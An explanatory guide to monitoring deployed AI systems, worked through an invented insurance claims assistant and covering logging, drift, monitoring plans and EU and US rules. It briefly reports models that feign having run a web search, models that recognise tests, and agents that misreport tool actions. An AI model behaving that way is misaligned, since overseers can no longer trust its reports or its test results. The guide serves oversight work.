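# Monitoring the risks of AI systems after deployment: red teaming, logs, snapshots, third-party risk and documentation

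## What monitoring a deployed AI system means and why earlier testing is not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after people start using it, to find out whether it still works as intended, what harm it does and what has changed since the last check. The practice is older than modern AI. By about 2008, software companies were building automated checks into every stage of a product's life, and machine-learning teams later adapted the practice to their models. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sketch this history in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They judge that the older tools provide only a small part of the monitoring that a more advanced AI system needs.

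A model is the trained program that takes in text, or sometimes images or sound, and produces a response. An AI system is the model together with its prompts, settings, data sources, tools, filters and interface. A fault in any of these other parts can change what the user gets even when the model is unchanged. The provider is the organization that develops and supplies a model or system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it in its own work or service.

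The worked examples use an invented claims assistant that handles 20,000 conversations a day with an insurance company's policyholders. The assistant uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and receives each request from the insurer over the network. The insurer has added a store of policy documents, which the system searches for passages relevant to the customer's question, and one tool, which opens a claim in the insurer's records. The insurer is the deployer, so it writes the standing instructions, chooses the documents and decides what the tool may do. It cannot look inside the model or stop the provider from changing how the servers run it. The tool makes the system's mistakes more serious, because a wrongly opened claim creates work for other people.

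### The NIST definition and the study behind it

The March 2026 report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, so a trial with one branch office counts. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including evaluation and information gathering. The report covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, not wider matters such as economic trends or the spread of AI models.

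This broad definition covers both a clerk at the insurer who reads fifty conversations every Friday and a program that scores all 20,000 every night. It does not specify whether either is enough.

Staff of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began the study with 23 papers, from which they drafted a set of monitoring categories, using three language models to produce alternative drafts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. The report acknowledges about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies. It also gives a total of over 250 participants, but the workshop attendance figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the reviewed literature, which had grown to 87 papers by the cutoff in June 2025, was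 sorted the same way. The study produced six categories of monitoring, from functionality to large-scale impacts, and a long list of unsolved problems.

Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations in the report come from notes and chat logs. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, with some overlap. The report is good evidence of what people in the field find difficult, but much weaker evidence of how often deployed systems fail, because the study did not set out to count failures.

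### Why a system that passed its tests can fail in use

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

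That expectation fails in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers all began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The answers vary because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. When two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that word. When the researchers used software that keeps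 the order the same at any load, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software was slower, and in a separate trial 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An insurer that rents its model cannot choose to accept slower answers in exchange for consistent ones.

Small changes to a prompt's wording make the answers vary more. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, distinct answers made up about 24 percent of runs when the prompt was identical and the temperature was 0. With slightly altered prompts, the figure was 57 percent. These counts include any difference in the text, even when both answers are correct, as with Feynman's birthplaces above, so they don't measure how often the variation turns a right answer into a wrong one.

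Testers therefore have to treat failure as a rate. Suppose the claims assistant gets a certain question about flood cover wrong one time in fifty. A single test of that question will pass 98 percent of the time, and ten tests will all pass 82 percent of the time. Rarer failures are harder to find. If a serious error occurs in one conversation in 10,000, then 1,000 test conversations have about a 90 percent chance of showing none (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). Once the assistant is live, the same error happens about twice a day. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the insurer would need to test about 30,000 conversations, as many as the live assistant handles in a day and a half.

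Even that calculation makes the tests look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that test conversations are a representative sample of real ones, which they rarely are. Test writers tend to ask one clear question at a time, while a real policyholder may write in fragments, from a phone, about a claim that a late parent opened under another policy number. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues criticize AI developers' tests for the same reason in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The test sets can be too narrow to cover what people do with a model, and developers often deliberately choose prompts likely to cause trouble, which is useful for stress-testing but makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use.

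The researchers work at OpenAI, so they could check this against the company's own traffic. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model release to the next. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of the 13, about as many as guessing would. The researchers then took past conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This method, which is closer to real use, got the direction right in 12 of the 13.

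Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a deployer with access to real conversations should test on them. The better method still made some large errors. One involved "calculator hacking", a misbehavior that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For the later GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation, but the live rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the live product. At the claims assistant's volume, counting just one reply per conversation, the forecast rate would mean one case every three days, and the live rate would mean seven a day.

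A test result also describes a system only as it was on the day of the test, and systems change. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Three changes to the surrounding product caused the drop. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On March 26, it shipped a buggy change to how the product stores and reuses earlier material. On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse.

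Internal tests before the first change had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users soon found the product less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic writes that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. A deployer who rents the model and sees only its replies would probably have had a harder time than Anthropic, which had full access to its own settings and records.

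A model's behavior can also change considerably while it is deployed. In the OpenAI data, the typical misbehavior rate varied more within a single deployment than between one model and its successor. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI was also updating its standing instructions to the models in those months, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The changes still matter to anyone running a live system, because users encountered them whatever the cause.

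Finally, some models can tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models score transcripts of tests and of real use on whether they looked like tests. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models were asked outright, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted, and a model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it. But OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. A careful answer to an obvious test question is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use than a careful answer to a customer.

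### What each monitoring activity contributes

Suppose that one Monday the claims assistant starts telling customers that their policy covers storm damage to garden fences, and it does not.

The insurer first checks the log, a time-stamped record of what the system received, did and returned. The linked log entries for one task, including each model call and tool call, form a trace. The traces can show which customers got the wrong answer, which passage the system retrieved from the document store, and whether it then opened claims, but they may not show why the problem began on Monday.

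To find out what changed, the insurer needs records to compare. A system snapshot records every component and setting that shaped the system's behavior at one time. Comparing Sunday's snapshot with Monday's might reveal a new edition of a policy document or a different model version. But the provider may have changed something that the insurer cannot see. An output snapshot helps in that case because it records the system's answers, at one time, to a fixed set of prompts called the reference set. If the set includes a question about fences, the new answer will differ from the old one whether the insurer or the provider caused the change. An output snapshot can miss changes that affect only questions outside the set, and one changed answer is weak evidence of a change in the system because answers vary anyway.

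The insurer is looking for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, in its behavior, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct answers. If a storm brings in thousands of questions about fences, the inputs have drifted. If the assistant starts to answer the same question differently, its behavior has drifted. And if the insurer rewrites the policy so that it no longer covers fences, an answer that used to be correct becomes wrong even though the assistant has not changed. To track drift from week to week, the insurer needs an indicator, a quantity that bears on a named risk, such as the share of newly opened claims that staff later cancel. A threshold is the value of the indicator at which the insurer must take a stated action, such as switching off the tool.

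All of this depends on a failure having already appeared, in live use or in a saved prompt. Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a red teamer might pose as a policyholder and try to persuade the assistant to open a claim on somebody else's policy, even if no customer has tried this yet.

Third-party risk comes from models, data, tools or services that another organization supplies. In the claims assistant, the largest of these is the model itself. Checks on the supplier cover weaknesses in the parts that the insurer did not build and cannot inspect. Lack of visibility is a common complaint, and participants in the NIST workshops said they could not see what outside applications would do with their data.

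An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. If the assistant opened claims for fences and the insurer paid them, that was an incident. The definition also covers a fence claim that a clerk caught an hour before payment. Others use the term more loosely, and Rao and colleagues cite work that describes "AI incident" as a fairly new term without a clear definition.

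The analyst who works out what happened on Monday is usually not the person who can correct the document store, and neither of them decides whether to repay customers. Documentation lets them all work from the same information. Its basic unit is the finding, which records a conclusion from monitoring along with its evidence, severity, owner and outcome. A finding can also improve later tests. After incidents with a long-running model in internal use, OpenAI paused the deployment and built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behavior in deployment. The insurer could do the same on a small scale by adding the fence question to its reference set, in its customers' words.

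## Deciding what to monitor, how often and who is responsible

A monitoring plan sets out which risks an organization will watch, how often it will check them and who must act on the findings. Without a plan, a team tends to measure only what its software already records, such as response times, and to learn about everything else from complaints.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which a deployer can use as a checklist when listing its risks. The right-hand column has example indicators for the claims assistant, but a real plan would need several indicators for most categories.

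| Category | What it checks | Example indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled answers about cover that a claims handler marks as wrong |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Share of messages that get no reply within ten seconds |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality help | Share of customers who phone about the same matter within two days |
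| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Number of claims opened on a policy that the customer does not hold |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and internal rules | Number of conversations that start without the notice that the customer is talking to an AI system |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system's wider effects are good for people | Gap between customers over 70 and the rest in the share of reported losses that become claims |

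The categories overlap a little. A claim opened on a stranger's policy might come from an attack, a malfunction or both, and it may also break data protection law. The insurer's choice of category for such a risk matters little, as long as the risk is on the list.

Operations and compliance were the categories that received the least comment in both the NIST workshops and the literature. Security came up more in the papers than in the workshops. Human factors came up more in the workshops, which leads Rao and colleagues to suggest that researchers have neglected it. These counts measure what people talk about, so an insurer should not use them to rank its own risks.

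Large-scale impacts are the hardest to quantify. Rao and colleagues cite the worry that a harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case. The age gap in the table is one attempt to measure such a harm. Comparing the two age groups could show that older customers give up more often, which no individual conversation would reveal.

### Writing the plan

The plan has one entry for each risk. The insurer names the risk, chooses an indicator that would change if the risk became real, and records the indicator's normal value as a baseline. It then sets a threshold, names an owner, decides how often to check the indicator, and writes down what the owner must do when the indicator reaches the threshold.

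One risk is that the assistant opens claims it should not. Suppose it opens 1,000 claims a day, one for every 20 conversations, and staff normally cancel 20 of them as mistakes.

| Step | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant opens claims for losses that the policy does not cover |
| Indicator | Share of one day's new claims that staff cancel as mistakes within three days |
| Baseline | 2 percent (20 of 1,000), the average over the first eight weeks |
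| Threshold | 3.5 percent (35 of 1,000) for any one day |
| Owner | The head of claims, or a named deputy |
| Frequency | Daily; after any known change, staff also read the first 100 claims opened that day |
| Action | Switch off the tool the same day, pass new claims to staff, and read the canceled claims to find the cause |

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. Even if nothing changes, the number of canceled claims will vary from day to day. If each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being a mistake, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 4.4. A threshold of 25 would then be reached by chance about once a week, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A threshold of 35 would be reached by chance about once in two years. If a fault doubled the average from 20 to 40 a day, the count would reach 35 on about 80 percent of days.

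Real mistakes are less predictable than this because they come in clusters. One bad document or storm can produce thirty similar errors in an afternoon. The insurer should therefore check the calculated threshold against its eight weeks of actual counts, and raise it if the counts on ordinary days often come close to it.

A baseline also records only what is usual. If the assistant was already making an avoidable mistake in its first eight weeks, that mistake is part of the 2 percent, and the indicator will never flag it. The insurer has to decide separately whether 2 percent is acceptable. Some workshop participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted deviations of a set size to trigger a review or a correction. Baselines are hard to establish partly because, after deployment, finding out which answers were right is often slow, expensive or impossible. The claims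 assistant is a fairly easy case, since staff handle every claim anyway and their cancellations supply the correct answer, though up to three days late.

Plans most easily go wrong in the choice of indicator, and participants named two well-known problems. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Canceled claims are easy to count, but a customer who gives up after being wrongly told that a loss is not covered leaves no claim to cancel. To find those cases, somebody has to read conversations that ended without a claim. The other is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to control it. If the claims department's bonus depended on a low cancellation rate, staff might let doubtful claims through.

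The last two decisions, the owner and the action, are easy to leave vague. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The head of claims is a good choice of owner only if the insurer has authorized that person to switch off the tool without waiting for a meeting.

### Choosing how often to check

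The faster harm builds up, the shorter the gap between checks must be. Suppose a fault doubles the rate of wrongly opened claims, adding 20 a day, and the insurer can correct about 100 extra claims before the backlog starts to delay genuine ones. The insurer then has five days to find and stop the fault. Staff take up to three days to cancel a claim, so the count for the first faulty day is complete only on the fourth day, and by then the assistant has opened 80 extra claims. A daily check gives the insurer about a 96 percent chance of seeing the fault by the fifth day, but a weekly check could easily miss the deadline.

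If the insurer wanted more time, it could use a faster indicator, such as the number of claims the assistant opens each hour. That number is available immediately, but it is a weaker signal because a real storm would also raise it.

Some harms, such as the assistant showing a customer somebody else's medical details, are so severe that the threshold is a single case. Software then has to check every conversation, because a clerk who reads fifty conversations every Friday would see a one-in-10,000 error only about once every four years.

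Harms that develop slowly need less frequent checks. The difference between older and younger customers is unlikely to change much in a day, and one day's claims are too few to separate a real difference from chance. A quarterly comparison would be more informative.

Regular checks suit gradual change, but many changes are sudden, such as a new model version, a rewritten instruction, a new edition of a policy document or a flood. The old baseline may no longer hold after such an event, so the insurer should check straight away. The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints arrived within about six weeks, so a team that relied on quarterly reviews could have missed all of them until after they had caused harm. An insurer that rents its model still needs regular checks, because the provider may change something without telling it.

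There is no agreed standard for what to monitor, how often or who is responsible. Participants in the NIST study asked how often to monitor, whether to do it on a fixed schedule or in response to events, and whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous. There is also no settled answer in the literature on when an organization may stop re-evaluating a model, for instance once it withdraws the model or once more powerful ones are in use. Participants also disagreed about scope. Some asked whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk or the particular use, and others asked when an AI feature in an ordinary commercial product is too minor to monitor separately. An insurer faces that last question whenever its email program adds a writing assistant. The arithmetic above gives a defensible answer for one risk, but nobody has validated it as a general method.

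### What the provider and the deployer can each see

The insurer knows what its policies cover, which documents the assistant retrieved, and which claims its staff canceled. It does not know what data the provider used to train the model, when the provider changes the servers, or whether other companies are having the same trouble.

The provider's engineers, by contrast, can inspect the model and its settings and, where contracts allow, compare traffic from many customers. They might spot a fault that affects each customer too rarely for any one of them to notice. But they can't tell whether an answer about garden fences is right, because they don't have the insurer's policies or know what happened to the claim. Rao and colleagues cite an index of developers' transparency, which found that developers don't know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or collects the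 information from its customers, and passes it on.

Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Deployers usually don't have access to the training data either.

Sharing more information would help, but the law limits it. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to disclose their information. Some use is also hidden from both parties. Workshop participants pointed out that employees sometimes put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts, which an employer's monitoring plan won't cover.

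Given these limits, the insurer should watch outcomes, its own documents and instructions, and what the tool does. The provider should watch the model's general behavior, the reliability of its servers and misuse across customers, and it should announce changes. The handover between them is the risky part. If the insurer finds that the tool's answers have changed but its own components have not, someone has to tell the provider, and the plan should name that person in advance. The NIST participants did not settle who should monitor or who should fix problems after an incident. They also asked how to spare end users the work of checking answers, which tends to fall to them when nobody else has accepted it.

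### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them. The two main classes of high-risk system are AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 72, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires these providers to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. They must actively collect and analyze data, from deployers or other sources, on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the AI system still complies with the Act. The AI system's technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan.

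The original Act required the European Commission to impose a standard template for that plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organization. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, providers that already run a monitoring system under certain product laws may build the new elements into it if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions may do the same for some Annex III systems.

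Secondary sources disagree about when Article 72 takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to products under Section A of Annex I. The legal text gives this reading some support, because the Act as a whole applies from that date, the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX.

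However, Article 72 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also counts the classification rules among the postponed provisions. Until those rules apply, Article 72 is in force but has no systems to cover. The amended Article 111 supports this conclusion. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new Chapter III dates from the Act, apart from its outright prohibitions, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It would be odd if a provider had to monitor a product in late 2026 and could then stop in 2028. In practice, then, the duty starts on these dates:

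| Class of high-risk system | When Article 72 binds the provider |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as machinery | Never directly; the separate machinery rules must reflect Article 72 by 2 August 2028 |
| Any of the first two classes, if already on the market before its date | Only after a significant change in design |
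| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For older systems, the duty depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so a provider can keep selling an unchanged design without taking on the duty. The Commission's template is due only three months before the first deadline, which leaves providers of Annex III systems little time to use it.

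The Act's definition of a provider is broader than the everyday one. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole law, a provider includes any organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The insurer did that when it combined a rented model with its own documents and tool. Its claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the insurance entry in Annex III concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. If the assistant were high-risk, the insurer would probably owe the Article 72 monitoring duty itself, and the company that supplies the model would be the provider of the model only. An insurer that builds a pricing system for life or health cover in the same way should not assume that the monitoring duty falls on its supplier.

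Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties, which start on the postponed Chapter III dates. They must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. Some deployers, including public bodies and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover how long and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must update it when any of this changes. Much of a monitoring plan could come from this assessment. Separate provisions of the Act cover keeping logs and reporting serious incidents.

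General-purpose models, such as the one the insurer rents, come under different rules. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for their providers in July 2025. For the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm, signatories commit to gathering information after release, for example from user feedback and independent evaluators, and using it to judge whether the risks are still acceptable.

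The code also requires them to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the allocation of responsibilities as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification. A similar split would suit the insurer. The board could oversee the risk, the head of claims could own it, an analyst could run the measurements, and internal audit could check that the arrangement works.

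The United States has no general equivalent of Article 72. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is voluntary. Organizations that follow it plan their monitoring, define roles and how often reviews take place, monitor how a system behaves in production, and have plans for user feedback, appeals, incident response and retiring the system. They choose their own indicators and thresholds.

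Banks have more detailed advice in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on April 17, 2026. Under this guidance, ongoing monitoring means evaluating whether a model performs as expected while products, clients and markets change. How often a bank reports on a model should depend on the type of model, whether new data or methods have appeared, and the model's "materiality". Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output.

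The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank has to work out suitable controls for those systems from its own risk management practices. If a bank ran a copy of the claims assistant, the guidance would cover its older credit-scoring models but not the assistant. The general principles still transfer well, and an insurer is free to use them.

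### Cost, competition and the case for scaling effort to risk

Thorough monitoring is expensive. If reading one conversation takes three minutes, reading 20,000 conversations a day would take 1,000 hours, the full working day of 125 people. Software can read them for less, but workshop participants told NIST that computing costs are also a barrier, especially when AI agents carry out long tasks with many steps. Skilled staff are also hard to hire, and an organization without them may measure the wrong things and then trust the results too much.

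Competition makes the cost harder to accept. Some participants said customers have no reason to pay extra for monitoring, and others described a culture of moving fast even where mistakes are dangerous. A company that looks hard for failures may also end up with a worse public record than a rival that doesn't, which gives it a reason not to share what it finds.

Another complaint is administrative burden. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were formally exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. By then the system under study may have changed. European lawmakers accepted a version of this argument when they dropped the compulsory template and postponed the high-risk rules, citing a heavier compliance burden than they had expected.

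These objections count strongly against monitoring everything equally, but much less against monitoring the worst risks well. The daily check on canceled claims adds almost no work, because staff already cancel the claims. Reading 200 conversations a day would take ten hours of work, and the insurer could choose most of them from conversations in which the assistant opened or refused a claim. Questions about office hours might need only a monthly sample. Similarly, Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, and SR 26-2 advises closer oversight of more material models.

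A weakness of scaling monitoring to risk is that the risk rating may be wrong or out of date. An assistant that only answers questions might rightly be rated low-risk, but it could easily keep that rating after someone gives it a tool that opens claims. Under SR 26-2, even when a bank judges a model immaterial, it may still need to monitor the model's performance and the conditions under which it could become material. The insurer could write those conditions into its plan, for example by requiring a new rating whenever the assistant gains a tool or its traffic doubles.

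Ratings can also be too low because the people who set them would have to pay for the monitoring. The head of claims may have promised savings from the assistant, and a low rating protects those savings. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise to question a model, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the organization to get something changed. For the insurer, this could mean that someone outside the claims department has to approve every low rating and every threshold.

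## Logging what the system does

Under the monitoring plan, staff must read the canceled claims and find the cause. They can do that only if the log has enough detail to reconstruct each conversation. Nobody can add missing fields afterward, so the insurer has to choose what to log before it knows what it will investigate.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. Investigators need to know which model version was used, which prompt template and settings were active, and who had approved them. At many organizations, they would have to piece this together from configuration files, development tools and email threads.

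### What each entry should contain

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Time, in a single time zone | Did the wrong answer come before or after a known change? |
| Session identifier | Which other messages belong to the same conversation? |
| Versions of the model, instructions, documents, tool and filters | Which components produced this answer? |
| Full prompt as sent | What information did the model have? |
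| Retrieved documents | Did the search find the right passage? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the system do, and did it work? |
| Filter decisions | Did a filter block or change anything, and under which rule? |
| Output | What did the customer read? |
| Human override | Did anyone correct the system, and why? |

Teams overlook the full prompt more easily than any other log field because it looks like a copy of the customer's message. A customer may type nine words, but the model receives them together with the insurer's standing instructions, the earlier messages and several passages from the policy documents. Nobody could rerun the request from a log of the nine words alone.

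Human overrides are easy to lose for a different reason. The clerk cancels a claim in the claims database, so the cancellation never passes through the assistant's software. The insurer has to record the claim number in both systems to connect their records.

### One trace from the claims assistant

This is the trace of one of the fence conversations. The customer has the insurer's Standard home policy, which does not cover fences.

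| Time | Operation | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:14:02.1 | Invoke agent | Session 7F3A, assistant version 41, Standard policy; the customer asks whether storm damage to a fence is covered |
| 09:14:02.3 | Retrieval | Search of the policy documents, edition 9; the result is passage 412, from the Premier policy |
| 09:14:02.6 | Chat (model call) | Prompt as sent: instructions version 12, the customer's message and passage 412; temperature 0; model requested and model that answered; the reply is a request to open a claim |
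| 09:14:04.0 | Execute tool | Inputs: the customer's policy number, "storm, fence"; result: claim 873 opened |
| 09:14:04.4 | Chat (model call) | Prompt as sent: all of the above plus the tool's result; the reply tells the customer that the fence is covered and gives the claim number |
| 09:14:05.6 | Output filter | Rule set 6; passed without changes |
| 09:14:05.7 | Output | The reply as the customer saw it |
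| Wed 11:20:00.0 | Human override | A clerk cancels claim 873; reason: fences not covered |

The trace shows that the mistake was in the search, which fetched a passage from the wrong policy. The model repeated that passage accurately. Rewriting the model's instructions might hide the problem, but the search needs fixing. The filter didn't catch the error because it had no rule about cover.

To find out why the search started doing this on Monday, the insurer still has to compare edition 9 of the documents with the previous one.

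### How logging an agent differs from logging a chatbot

A chatbot that only answers questions can do harm only through what it writes, so a record of each prompt and reply, with the versions in use, covers most of what an investigator would want. An agent also acts, and its final message may misreport what it did. The claims assistant might tell a customer that it has opened a claim when the tool returned an error. It might also open the same claim twice because the first confirmation arrived late, and then mention only one. In both cases the conversation looks normal, and the fault shows only in the tool's log entries.

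The log also has to distinguish requests from actions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a model call as one that "generates a response or requests a tool call". The model can only request the tool call, and the software around it controls whether the call is carried out. If the model requests to open a claim on a stranger's policy and a permission check blocks it, the attempt is important information for the insurer, but neither the claims database nor a log of completed actions would show it.

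Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, so every log entry needs a link to the step that caused it. An analyst could reconstruct the order of steps from timestamps alone if the agent used one tool and ran for a few seconds, but not if it ran for hours, started several tasks at once or handed work to other agents.

Longer tasks also make the log grow faster than the conversation, because each model call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If ten turns add 4 kB each, the conversation comes to 40 kB, but the ten complete prompts come to about 220 kB (4 + 8 + 12 and so on up to 40). The insurer can avoid this by storing each message and passage once and having each log entry list, in order, the pieces that made up the prompt.

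### OpenTelemetry as a common format

The model service, the document search and the claims tool may come from different suppliers. If each one names its fields differently, someone has to translate them before anyone can follow a conversation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names and formats for this data. Its term for the timed record of one operation in a trace is "span". Most of the operation names in the trace above are OpenTelemetry's. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers to add the name of the tool, model or data source to each operation name so that its software can display the steps properly.

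OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields for every call to an agent, the type of operation and the provider. Others, such as the conversation identifier and the agent's version, are required when available. Temperature and token counts are recommended. The standing instructions and the full messages are "opt-in", so software should record them only if somebody turns this on. An insurer that installs a standard logging library and keeps the default settings may therefore record the length of every reply but not its text.

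The conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. The insurer might always request a model by its general name while the provider answers with a particular dated version. The insurer could then detect an unannounced update from a change in the second field alone, provided that the service reports the version accurately.

The format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in all five releases from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the provider. The project also stopped recording every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced too many events to search easily. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. As of August 21, that repository had no official release, and the project still labeled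 the conventions "Development".

If one of the insurer's indicators counts entries by field name, the count drops to zero after a software update renames the field. When the indicator counts errors, this looks like good news. The insurer can easily spot such a break if each entry records the version of the conventions. Wang, who writes for a company that sells a gateway for AI traffic, also points out that a gateway logs only what passes through it. If the claims assistant searches its documents locally, the retrieval step won't appear unless the insurer logs it separately. The insurer can add its own fields, such as the clerk's reason for canceling a claim, alongside the standard ones.

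### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. The head of claims might want to hide a bad week, or an intruder a break-in. A hash chain makes most edits detectable.

A hash function turns any data into a short code, called a hash, and different inputs almost always give different hashes. In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy rule shows the principle: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 500.

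| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search returned passage 412 | 7 × 500 + 412 = 3,912 | 912 |
| 2. Tool opened claim 873 | 7 × 912 + 873 = 7,257 | 257 |
| 3. Clerk canceled claim 873 | 7 × 257 + 873 = 2,672 | 672 |

Suppose someone changes passage 412 to passage 415 to make the search look correct. An auditor who recalculates the hash for entry 1 gets 915, but the log contains 912. If the forger also changes the stored hash to 915, the hash for entry 2 comes out as 278 instead of 257. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because the hash for entry 3 was calculated from the hash for entry 2.

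A forger who can rewrite the whole log can still recalculate every hash. The forged chain would be consistent but end in 819 instead of 672, and an auditor would notice only with a copy of 672 kept where the forger could not reach it. The auditor would need the same copy to notice if the forger deleted entry 3, since the first two entries still form a valid chain. The insurer should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. A forger could then escape detection only by altering entries recorded since the last copy was sent.

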